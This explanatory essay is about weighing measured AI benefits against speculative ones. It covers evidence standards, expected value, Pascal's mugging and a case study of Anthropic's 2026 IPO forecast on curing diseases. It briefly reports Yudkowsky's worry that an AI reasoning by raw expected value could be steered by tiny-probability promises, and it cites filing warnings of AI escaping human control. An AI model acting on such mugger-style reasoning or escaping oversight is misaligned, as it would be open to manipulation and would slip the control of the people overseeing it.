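# Verifiable present benefits of AI and promised future gains: how policymakers and the public can weigh them

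## How a measured benefit differs from a promised one

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people used to do by thinking, such as reading a scan or proving a theorem. The companies that build these systems, and the governments that back them, justify them by citing both improvements that somebody has already measured and promised future ones, some of them enormous, such as an end to most major diseases. Speakers often combine the two kinds of claim in a single sentence. A government deciding whether to subsidise a data centre or pass a safety law has to separate them, because they need different kinds of checking.

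A *verifiable benefit* is an improvement that someone has already measured against what would have happened without the AI system, using evidence that outsiders can check. A *speculative gain* is a future benefit that depends on capabilities, institutions or events that nobody has yet observed. A speculative gain can still be likely. For example, a shorter commute over an unfinished bridge is speculative until the bridge opens, but most commuters would be right to count on it.

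Both measured and promised benefits can carry weight in a decision. *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations' review of the evidence for European policymakers, says that to justify its share of money and attention, AI must either already be driving substantial changes or have a plausible case for transforming society in the near future. Under this test, a critic who shows that present benefits are small has not refuted the forecast, and a company whose forecast looks doubtful can still point to its present results.

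### The scale of evidence

Very few claims sit neatly at one end or the other. Take a city council that is thinking of buying an AI tool to draft replies to tenants who write in about repairs. (The council is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

The vendor first demonstrates the tool to the council by giving it a letter about a broken boiler, and the tool writes a polite, accurate reply. This shows only that the tool can answer one letter, chosen by the vendor. The vendor then presents a benchmark score, which is the result on a fixed set of problems that every competing product also faces, such as acceptable replies to 92% of 500 old letters. This is better evidence, but the Centre for Future Generations relays two common criticisms of benchmarks: scores may not carry over to messier settings where problems have less structure, and companies can tune a model to a particular test or report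 only their best results. The Centre puts more trust in direct comparisons with human experts on real tasks, and in studies of successful deployments. The comparisons are a clear improvement, but studies of successful deployments are less of one because they don't show how often the tool fails.

The council runs a pilot and asks its clerks how much time the tool saves, and they say forty minutes a day. This self-report concerns real work, but it relies on the clerks' memory and goodwill, and nobody timed the same clerks without the tool. For better evidence, the council could run a randomised trial, a study that assigns people or tasks by chance to use or not use a system, so that researchers can credit the difference to the system. It could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of 200 clerks and compare the two groups. A further step is to measure the effect on a whole population, which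 here means whether tenants across the country get their boilers mended sooner.

The scale ranks evidence by how close it is to what people care about, which does not always match how reliable it is. A careful benchmark can be better evidence than a careless survey. Population figures are the closest to real life but also the hardest to interpret, because there is no identical country without the tool to compare against. A claim can also move along the scale as someone makes it. If the trial finds a saving of twenty minutes a day, and a minister multiplies that by every clerk in the country and announces the total, the minister has turned a measured benefit into a speculative gain.

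Measuring an AI system's benefit means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. The second outcome is called the *counterfactual*. Suppose someone with a cold takes a herbal remedy and feels well a week later. Most colds clear up in about a week anyway, so the remedy may have had no effect, and nobody can observe the same week both with and without it. Assigning a tool by lot creates two groups that are alike on average, so the group without the tool can serve as the counterfactual. If a council let its clerks choose instead, the keen ones might pick the tool, and the council would credit the software with results that came from their keenness.

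The scenario without the system can also include other improvements, since a tool that works much better than the old routine may still do worse than a simpler change, such as a better form letter. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a guide for public-service organisations, tells buyers to ask whether simpler process improvements or automation without AI would reach the same goal, and how else they could spend the money.

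A *surrogate measure* is an early, easily measured result that stands in for the outcome people care about. A man who wants a healthier heart might count his steps, because he can check them every evening but won't know the effect on his heart for twenty years. The count is useful only as long as it tracks his health, which it may not do if he walks more but also eats more. The council's surrogate is minutes saved per letter. Clerks might spend those minutes arranging more repairs or writing longer letters, and the council can't find out which by measuring the minutes more precisely.

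### Probability times size

Economists and philosophers usually use *expected value* to compare a sure benefit with an uncertain one. They multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a school raffle sells 200 tickets for one £100 hamper. Each ticket has a 1 in 200 chance of winning, so its expected value is 50p, and a £1 ticket is a poor investment unless the buyer also values supporting the school.

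Apply the same sum to public programmes. One is sure to save 1,000 lives. Another has a 0.1% chance of saving a million and otherwise saves nobody:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The two programmes have equal expected value. If the possible gain doubled from one million lives to two million, the uncertain programme would have twice the expected value of the certain one. A speculative gain can therefore outweigh a measured one in a policy argument if it is large enough, even when nobody has shown that it is likely.

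Many people, and most institutions, refuse to treat the two programmes alike, partly because of *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown odds. An LSE blog describes the thought experiment behind the idea, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Asked to bet on a colour, most people prefer the first urn, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second urn. The raffle's odds are known, like those of the first urn, whereas somebody had to guess the long-shot programme's 0.1%.

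Avoiding ambiguous bets isn't necessarily a mistake. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, points out that in the typical experiment someone else knows the mixture, and that it is sensible to avoid betting against a better-informed party. When Chen removed that imbalance but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. A government listening to an AI company faces the same imbalance, because the company knows far more about its own systems. However, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison, in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, found that people avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely but weakly seek it when a gain is unlikely. If that holds outside the laboratory, vague odds could make the promise of a large but unlikely gain slightly more attractive.

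Officials also have to answer for their choices. A minister who funds the sure programme can point to the result, while one who funds the long shot will have nothing to show in 999 cases out of 1,000. An auditor will then struggle to tell a good bet that failed from a foolish one. This concern is about institutions, not the value of lives, but it matters because officials who could excuse every failure as "worth it in expectation" could also excuse careless ones.

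Philosophers raise a different worry, that multiplying probability by value can favor a nearly impossible gain over a certain one. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online essay on the problem, starts with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. B's expected value is ten lives, so it ranks higher. The expected value stays the same if the probability falls and the number of lives rises in proportion. Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, therefore also ranks above A. But a donor who picks Z lets one person die for a chance that will, in practice, never come up.

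In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the offer is worth a hundred in expectation, so he hands it over. The mugger never gives Pascal a good reason to believe him and only raises the promised payment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 post also called *Pascal's Mugging*, was concerned with how an AI would reason. He thought a person would laugh off such an offer and plan for the most likely outcome, but an AI that faithfully multiplied probabilities by payoffs would let tiny differences between tiny probabilities dominate its actions.

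The general view, called *fanaticism*, is that any certain benefit, however good, is worse than a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, if the prize is large enough. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) treats this as close to a refutation of expected value theory. In its example, a donor can save a thousand lives for sure through an anti-malaria charity, or fund research into a mythical substance that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, though it will almost certainly produce none.

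A common defence of expected value is that someone who keeps taking bets with good expected value will come out ahead over a long enough run, even if no single bet is ever repeated. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, describes this argument before attacking it. The argument works quite well for programmes with a 0.1% chance of success. A state that funded 1,000 independent programmes of this kind would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and funding 5,000 would raise the chance above 99%. The argument does not help to justify a bet with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success. It also requires the bets to be independent, and promises about AI may not be, since many of them depend on the same few technical advances.

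Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) challenges the intuition that it is wrong to pursue a long shot, on the grounds that people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people can't intuitively tell those risks apart, their aversion to long shots is weak evidence that pursuing one is wrong.

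Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with a devil who visits someone with a year to live. He offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years, then a thousand, and each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the odds by 0.1%. Every trade seems as good as the last, but after some 50,000 of them the person holds a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and dies. Anyone who thinks the final position absurd must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find problems on both sides, and note that even the cautious theories recommend some long-shot bets.

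Barrett's answer is to ignore tiny probabilities, but it is hard to specify which ones. If a donor ignores the best outcomes of any option when their total probability falls below some threshold, the mythical substance is ruled out. But if there is already a 1% chance of the glorious future whatever the donor does, research that raises that chance by 10⁻¹⁸ leaves the total above the threshold, so the research still comes out as the best option. Barrett therefore leans towards ignoring tiny chances of *making a difference*.

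Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, draws a different line, which is more useful for judging technology. He compares the mugger with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Both payoffs are very unlikely, but snow in Los Angeles fits everything people know about weather, while the mugger's magic would force them to abandon their understanding of the world. Kaczmarek thinks a rational person may ignore the outlandish offer but should still calculate whether the improbable one is worth taking. Philosophers still disagree. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

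For public decisions, though, most of the problems arise at probabilities much higher than 10⁻¹⁸. A 0.1% chance is nothing like a mugger's promise, and people buy insurance against less likely events. The stronger objection to the long-shot programme is that nobody can say whether its chance is 0.1% or one in a million, and at one in a million its expected value falls from 1,000 lives to one. The same objection applies to a *tail risk*, a low-probability event whose harm is so large that it can dominate the total. Someone who dismisses a vast gain because its probability is a guess should explain why they act on a vast danger whose probability is equally uncertain. They may have a reason, since some catastrophes leave no record before they happen, and waiting for better evidence then does more harm than it does with most promised gains.

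### Why a promise is hard to check

A prediction is less of a guess when people can check it against what happens, but promises about technology often can't be checked this way.

The simplest obstacle to testing a promise is a missing date. A claim that AI will "soon" transform public services can't be proven wrong, because the speaker can always say the change is still coming. Unstated conditions also make a promise hard to test. A promise of cheaper services may assume that staff will change their routines and that regulators will approve the product. If costs don't fall, the speaker can blame the staff or the regulator instead of the technology.

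Definitions also shift. The Centre for Future Generations found that writers use "transformative" AI for anything from a modest reorganisation of some industries to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that Microsoft had set one threshold at $100 billion in profit. A forecaster who was wrong under one meaning can therefore be right under another. Coyne finds the term "AI" similarly loose and says companies use it more for marketing than for description. She observes that many claims about what a product can do are really claims about what its makers expect it to do later. She adds that their belief in the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across the board, is unfounded. Her short guide does not establish that much stronger claim, but her point about product claims does not depend on it. A buyer can ask for a test of the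 current product.

Someone who forecasts a benefit usually gains from being believed. A company raising money or a minister defending a budget would like the audience to accept the forecast whether or not it is sound. The forecast may still be right, but the audience can learn much less from it because the speaker would probably have made it either way.

A promise can avoid most of these problems if it includes a date, a number and a condition. An example is "By the end of 2030 the median wait for a repair will be under ten days, on the council's published figures, if at least half of clerks use the tool." Anyone can later look up whether the wait fell below ten days.

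### Money and permission before the test

Vague promises matter more because people mostly act on them before seeing results. The sociology of expectations is the study of what happens in the meantime. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars in this field, dates from 2002, according to its *About the network*, and by 2006 Borup, Brown and colleagues had published a journal editorial on the subject, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The field's starting point is to look at the future as something people use in the present to gather resources and coordinate their work, rather than to look into it, as Brown and Michael (2003) suggest in *A Sociology of Expectations*.

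Brown and Michael take from Harro van Lente, another founder of the field, the idea that a technological promise works like an unwritten contract and can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Someone describes a future as within reach, and journalists and funders take notice. Researchers then choose projects that fit the description, and firms hire for them. By the time anyone asks whether to allow the work, or to relax a rule that blocks it, refusing looks like giving up the future that everyone has been preparing for. None of these steps requires a product to exist. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. It promised a convenient supply of donor tissue, but doctors still faced rejection and the danger that animal diseases would spread to the recipient.

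Competition speeds this up. Brown and Michael argue that as present markets fill up, firms compete over a more distant future, out of their competitors' sight. The Centre for Future Generations records a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors to put up to $500 billion into new data centres over four years, at a time when OpenAI's projected revenue for 2024 was $3.7 billion. The comparison applies only to the time of the commitment, and revenue measures what customers pay, not what the public gains. But on those figures, the investors were plainly paying for what they expected in the future.

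None of this shows that a given promise is empty. A field with no product on the market needs years of investment before anyone can test its claims, and nobody would fund that work without some expectation of success. A promise that attracts enough money and talent may help make itself true. Still, the Expectations Network describes early hype as often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes. Nik Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes scholars as buffeted between hype and disappointment, but concedes that this picture may be exaggerated.

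Past promises are harder to check because, as Brown and Michael note, people commonly redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened. Many promises are also made informally. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a paper on forecasting methods, describes technical developments as saturated with expectations, only some of which are official forecasts. When an expectation circulates in speeches and conversations, no one can be held to it ten years later.

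### How far a claim should move belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a company announces that its tool will halve the time tenants wait for repairs, and that a councillor had given this a 1% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 99). The company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and, because it has something to sell, with probability 0.8 even if the claim were false. The announcement therefore multiplies the councillor's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 99, which raises the councillor's belief from 1% to about 1.1%.

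Now suppose she has a successful trial result instead of the announcement. A trial of this design succeeds with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Success is therefore 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds become 16 to 99 and her belief rises to about 14%.

The same result is easier to see with whole numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 claims like this one, of which 100 are true. Companies would announce 90 of the true claims and 7,920 of the false ones, so only about 1% of the announcements a councillor might hear would be true. Trials would succeed for 80 of the true claims and 495 of the false ones, so true claims would make up 80 of the 575 successes, or 14%.

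The councillor's belief reaches only 14% after a successful trial because she started at 1%, and an improbable claim needs more than one good result to become likely. If a second, independent trial of the same kind also succeeded, her belief would rise to about 72%. If the first trial had failed, it would have fallen from 1% to about 0.2%. A colleague who started at 20% would rise to 22% after the announcement alone, or to 80% after the trial alone. Despite their different starting points, both learn a good deal from the trial and very little from the company's announcement.

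All of these figures depend on a useless tool having only a 0.05 chance of passing, and a careless or deliberately misleading study design can raise that chance. If the company measures ten independent outcomes and publishes whichever one succeeds, a useless tool passes about 40% of the time. The ratio then cannot exceed 2.5, and a councillor who started at 1% and knew about the ten outcomes would end at no more than about 2.5%. The announcement could also be stronger evidence than it is now. If the penalty for false claims were heavy enough to cut the company's probability of making one from 0.8 to 0.1, the same announcement would take her from 1% to about 8%.

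## The promise to cure major diseases, from a 2024 essay to a 2026 share offering

The end of major diseases is probably the best known of the large gains that AI companies promise, and one version of that promise is unusually well documented. Dario Amodei, a former biologist, is chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. He made a medical forecast in an essay in October 2024 and stood by it on social media in August 2026. In November 2026 he repeated it, without most of its original conditions, to people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares.

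### The forecast in 2024

The forecast in the essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, depends on "powerful AI", by which Amodei meant millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Once that existed, he thought, 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress could happen in five to ten, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). This tenfold speed-up would begin only when powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought might happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. The medical gains would come between 2031 and 2036 if it arrived in 2026, or between 2040 and 2045 if it arrived in 2035.

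The essay also included a separate goal for each disease. Amodei hoped to eliminate most cancers but allowed that rare or difficult ones might persist. He emphasised preventing Alzheimer's because existing damage could be hard to undo. He wanted better treatments for heart disease, and research that would cure or prevent most mental illness.

Amodei also argued that other factors could limit how much extra intelligence speeds up medical research. He listed the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules such as those for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. He expected these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then loosen as AI found ways around them. His essay therefore already contained most of what critics told him in 2026, and they disagree mainly about how quickly the limits would loosen.

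Leaders of rival companies were making similar promises. According to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade and of cutting ten years of drug discovery to a few weeks. At the launch of the $500 billion data-centre plan led by OpenAI and SoftBank, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the project could lead to a cancer vaccine that AI would devise within 48 hours (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). AI might conceivably design a vaccine in two days, but testing whether it works takes years.

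Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tied the promise to electricity. In September 2025, as the online publication Transformer recalled a year later, he wrote: "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. According to Transformer, the world's AI data centres already total an estimated 30 gigawatts. The lack of a cure doesn't refute Altman, because he wrote "maybe" and nobody has devoted 10 gigawatts to cancer. But his sentence gives no date and doesn't explain why ten gigawatts would be enough when five would not.

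### The August post

On 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people think it is deceptive. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own company, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, and that what would work was "actually curing cancer". Anthropic was then weeks away from an expected stock-market listing (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

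Amodei was conceding that the promise had stopped persuading people and that nobody had kept it yet, but he wasn't withdrawing it. In another remark on X that August, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, he said it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years", however crazy that sounded to ordinary people and biologists.

The record supports the concession. Transformer reported that investors had put over $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, and that no drug that its makers called AI-discovered had reached the market. More than 188,000 people were still dying of cancer every week. When a cancer vaccine from the drug company Moderna made headlines that month, people in Silicon Valley presented it as an AI discovery. Its developers had used machine learning, but began testing it on people in September 2022, before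 ChatGPT came out.

Some who replied to Amodei doubted that cures, even if they came, would earn the industry much trust. One OpenAI employee pointed out, as Constantin reports, that drug companies deliver medical advances all the time and remain among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with power.

The promise also doesn't settle how fast AI development should go. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would bear the *cost of delay* as much as almost anyone, meaning the benefits people lose or wait longer for when AI development slows. Transformer quotes her as saying she is willing to wait longer for a cure if that lets people approach AI more carefully.

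### What Anthropic told investors

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. It files a long document called a prospectus and then holds a roadshow, which consists of presentations to possible buyers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, is dated 26 October. The roadshow began on 10 November with a 42-minute video.

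*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the video Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Nine days later, when the shares began trading, he gave a more careful speech. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him as saying that "sufficiently powerful AI, working in concert with humans, could compress a century" of progress into a decade. He added that results so far were early and that clinical trials still take time.

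| Version | Goal | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Most cancers eliminated, Alzheimer's prevented, better heart treatments, most mental illness cured or prevented | 5 to 10 years | Powerful AI must exist first |
| Founders' letter, October 2026 | "Potentially" curing cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and major infectious diseases | None in the sentence | "If managed well" |
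| Roadshow video, 10 November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" | Under 10 years | "If we do this right", in a separate sentence |
| Listing-day speech, 19 November 2026 | A century of scientific and medical progress | 10 years | "Sufficiently powerful AI", working with humans |

The video's most important omission is the condition that powerful AI must come first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investor thinks powerful AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 and that, if it does, the cures have a 30% chance of following by 2036. The chance of cures by that route is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. An investor who hears the forecast without its condition may think the chance is 30%.

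Amodei might reply that the condition is nearly met. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026, and if it is about to, "less than a decade" from November 2026 is the essay's timetable with a start date. That is a fair reading, but it relies on two forecasts, that powerful AI is about to arrive and that the cures will follow in less than a decade. The condition also remains part of Anthropic's plans. The blog thezvi, in a close reading of the filing, describes the core of the business plan as AI that improves AI.

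The forecast also no longer sets different goals for different diseases. Preventing Alzheimer's in people who are now fifty would be a major achievement, but it would do little for those who already have it, and the disease would not be a relic in ten years. Grouping the four diseases together also makes the forecast less likely to come true, since all four efforts have to succeed. If each had an independent 60% chance, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. They aren't independent, because they rely on many of the same advances, so with a 60% chance for each, the combined chance would be somewhere between 13% and 60%.

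Unlike the essay, the video did set a deadline, so anyone can check in November 2036 whether these diseases are relics of the past. But Amodei didn't say how to measure that. A 90% fall in cancer deaths at each age would probably count and a 30% fall probably wouldn't, but the threshold between them is unclear.

### The evidence in the prospectus

The best-documented claims in Anthropic's offering are financial. The company took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to the end of September, according to Business Today, and US law holds it liable for misstating such figures to investors. This revenue is good evidence that customers find Claude useful, but it isn't evidence about disease. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, told CBS News that Claude's best-proven use is writing computer code. He thought Anthropic had not yet worked out how its life-science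 research would make money.

The offering's evidence on medicine comes from Anthropic's own reports. In their letter to investors, the seven founders wrote that Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write up a clinical trial "from months to minutes". This may well be true, and drug companies could confirm it, but writing time is only a proxy for how soon patients get a new drug. If a trial followed patients for five years and then took three months to write up, eliminating the writing time would save three months out of 63, or just under 5%.

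Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, also quotes the prospectus on Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The reported discovery is a past result that other biologists can check, but its medical value is a forecast, which Anthropic qualifies with "might", "potential" and "perhaps".

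In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, notes that people tend to describe AI's benefits in the future tense, and responds with benefits that she says have started to arrive. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. They also showed 1,762 births with a health worker present, although over 6,000 women had attended prenatal appointments.

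These tasks were for real organisations, so they are much better evidence than a demonstration. A health ministry would still want to know what happened next and whether any patient was better off. It also matters what would have happened without AI, because a clerk with a spreadsheet might have found the same spike, though later. The team in Burkina Faso is investigating the gap in births. If more women then give birth with a health worker present, Anthropic will have a much stronger example.

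The founders' written claims about curing disease are all forecasts, hedged with "potentially" and "if managed well". Amodei omitted these hedges when he spoke on video.

The same filing also contains warnings about AI's potential harms. In a draft that leaked before the filing, Anthropic disclosed that its technology poses "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. The draft gave 80 of its 261 pages to risks of all kinds. The public version is less direct. In it, Anthropic acknowledges narratives about AI's possible harms, including that it "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests*. The blog thezvi complains that the prospectus treats existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Elsewhere, however,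 the company warns directly of new bioweapons and of AI that evolves beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", Mint reports.

Investors have no more of a track record to go on for the catastrophe than for the cures. They also can't learn much from either passage about what Anthropic believes, because a company selling shares would mention the cures, and its lawyers would list the risks, whatever it believed. Both the cures and the dangers depend on the same capabilities, so an investor who takes the cures seriously because powerful AI is plausible should take the dangers seriously too.

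### How the law treats a forecast in a first share sale

American law usually protects companies that make forecasts. Under the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it covers neither the prospectus nor the roadshow video.

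Anthropic has other defences. The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. If the untrue statement is in the registration statement, buyers don't need to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If it was made in a roadshow, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. But a forecast is mostly opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism or forecasts that came with specific warnings.

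Amodei presented his claim as an opinion, with the words "I think", and has held the same view in public since 2024, so an investor would struggle to show that he was insincere. The investor would have a stronger complaint about the missing condition, although Anthropic could answer that the essay was public.

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, said the video's overpromises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush", according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. The comparison ignores the legally important distinction between claims about the future, like Amodei's, and claims about the present. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, after prosecutors showed that she had misrepresented what its machines could already do.

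Timing makes the law an even weaker check. The deadline for the forecast is November 2036, but private investors have at most three years to sue under the 1933 Act and five under the general anti-fraud rule, so their time runs out in 2029 and 2031, respectively.

### The listing

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026). The day before trading began, it raised the number to 980 million and the price to $83. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record, and a private sale to large investors added $26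 billion.

Kalinic wrote before the offering that the market would get to decide whether it believed Amodei. The share price can't show whether investors believed him, because they were buying shares in the whole company. The closing price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annual sales, which were running at roughly $81 billion by the end of October. Investors who pay that much expect a lot of growth, but someone who expected it to come from software and thought the cancer forecast was nonsense could still have bought the shares. Nobody knows how much the offering would have raised without the forecast.

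The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has promised nearly $900 billion to suppliers of computing power. The $107.3 billion from the two sales would cover about 12% of that, and later revenue and investors will have to provide most of the rest.

Amodei wanted public trust as well as money. In the video he said that the company which gets the risks right will have "the license to operate that society trusts". He has also used the forecast to argue for faster approval of new drugs.

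### Why drug developers doubt the timetable

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, accepted that AI could help treat cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, but called it impossible to cure them within ten years. Guzmán reports in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* that Lauterbach also said it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew so little about medicine or were deliberately deceiving the public. Amodei may instead be sincere but wrong, since he trained as a biologist and made much the same forecast when he had no shares to sell.

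The detailed objection is that medicine lacks other things more than it lacks intelligence. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said it would be amazing if Amodei's forecast came true, but that this was "not likely". He called the map of biology "still largely a blank page" and described proof from randomised human trials as the "long pole in the tent", the part that takes longest and delays everything else.

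A blank page is a problem because AI systems learn from data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had a large archive of shapes that biologists had already measured, and scientists could check its answers. Transformer points out that no such archive exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers can't watch the cells of a tumour change over time, because measuring what is in a cell kills it. Old records are of limited help because many are in paper notebooks and may leave out the variables that matter. According to Angelo, Ricks told an interviewer that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kinds of problem that drug discovery involves. The fraction is rhetorical, but his company uses AlphaFold and knows where it helps.

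Getting more data requires more experiments, and many of them can go only as fast as mice breed or tumours grow. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on ageing, told Transformer that researchers can't scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Robots can do some laboratory work, but he thinks they still struggle with biology, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals.

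Human trials come after the laboratory work. If doctors want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. Kalinic relays a figure from a user on X that the 20 most recently approved drugs took a mean of 14 years to get from their first test on a person to US approval. The figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from a social-media post and covers few drugs. At that pace, a drug first tested on a person in November 2026 would win approval around the end of 2040. To meet Amodei's deadline, it would have had to enter human trials by late 2022.

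AI can't shorten drug development much by speeding up only the laboratory work. Suppose a drug takes five years in the laboratory and 14 in trials and review, 19 in all. If AI cut the laboratory time to zero, the total would fall to 14 years, a 26% reduction. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require the whole process to take less than two years, which is impossible unless trials get shorter too.

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the timelines "complete BS" and offered the closest thing to a test of them. He said that Vertex had tried roughly 50 AI companies on about 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Vertex made a large effort and had every reason to want it to succeed. However, it was testing earlier tools, while Amodei's forecast concerns systems more capable than any scientist. Producing a drug "on its own" is also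 a very strict standard. A fairer test would compare Vertex's chemists with and without the tools.

The critics have interests of their own. Ricks and Leiden run companies that sell drugs, and Anthropic might compete with them if it developed cures itself. But Eli Lilly also pays for its employees to use Claude, and would profit greatly if AI made drug discovery ten times as productive.

### The case that the bottlenecks could loosen

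Amodei's best answer is that better tools could remove some of the reasons medicine is slow. A trial lasts for years because researchers are waiting for patients to relapse or die. If doctors had a biomarker, such as a blood measurement taken at three months, that reliably predicted survival, they could stop waiting sooner. AI might find good biomarkers in data that people can't easily interpret, and these could replace the long wait in several kinds of trial.

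Critics of Amodei's approach want this as well. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that improving a drug's odds of working doesn't make it faster to prove that it works. But she and Amodei both want better endpoints, the results a trial is designed to measure. She also wants more and faster early trials in people, which would produce some of the data that AI lacks.

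Transformer finds the plan a bit circular. AI could help validate biomarkers that make trials faster, but its training data would have to come from trials run at today's speed. Hospitals and drug companies already have some of this data, in records and stored samples from finished trials in which they know who survived. But a biomarker that works in old samples must still be shown to work for new drugs. A treatment can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer, and a regulator who accepts the wrong surrogate for survival will approve drugs that don't work.

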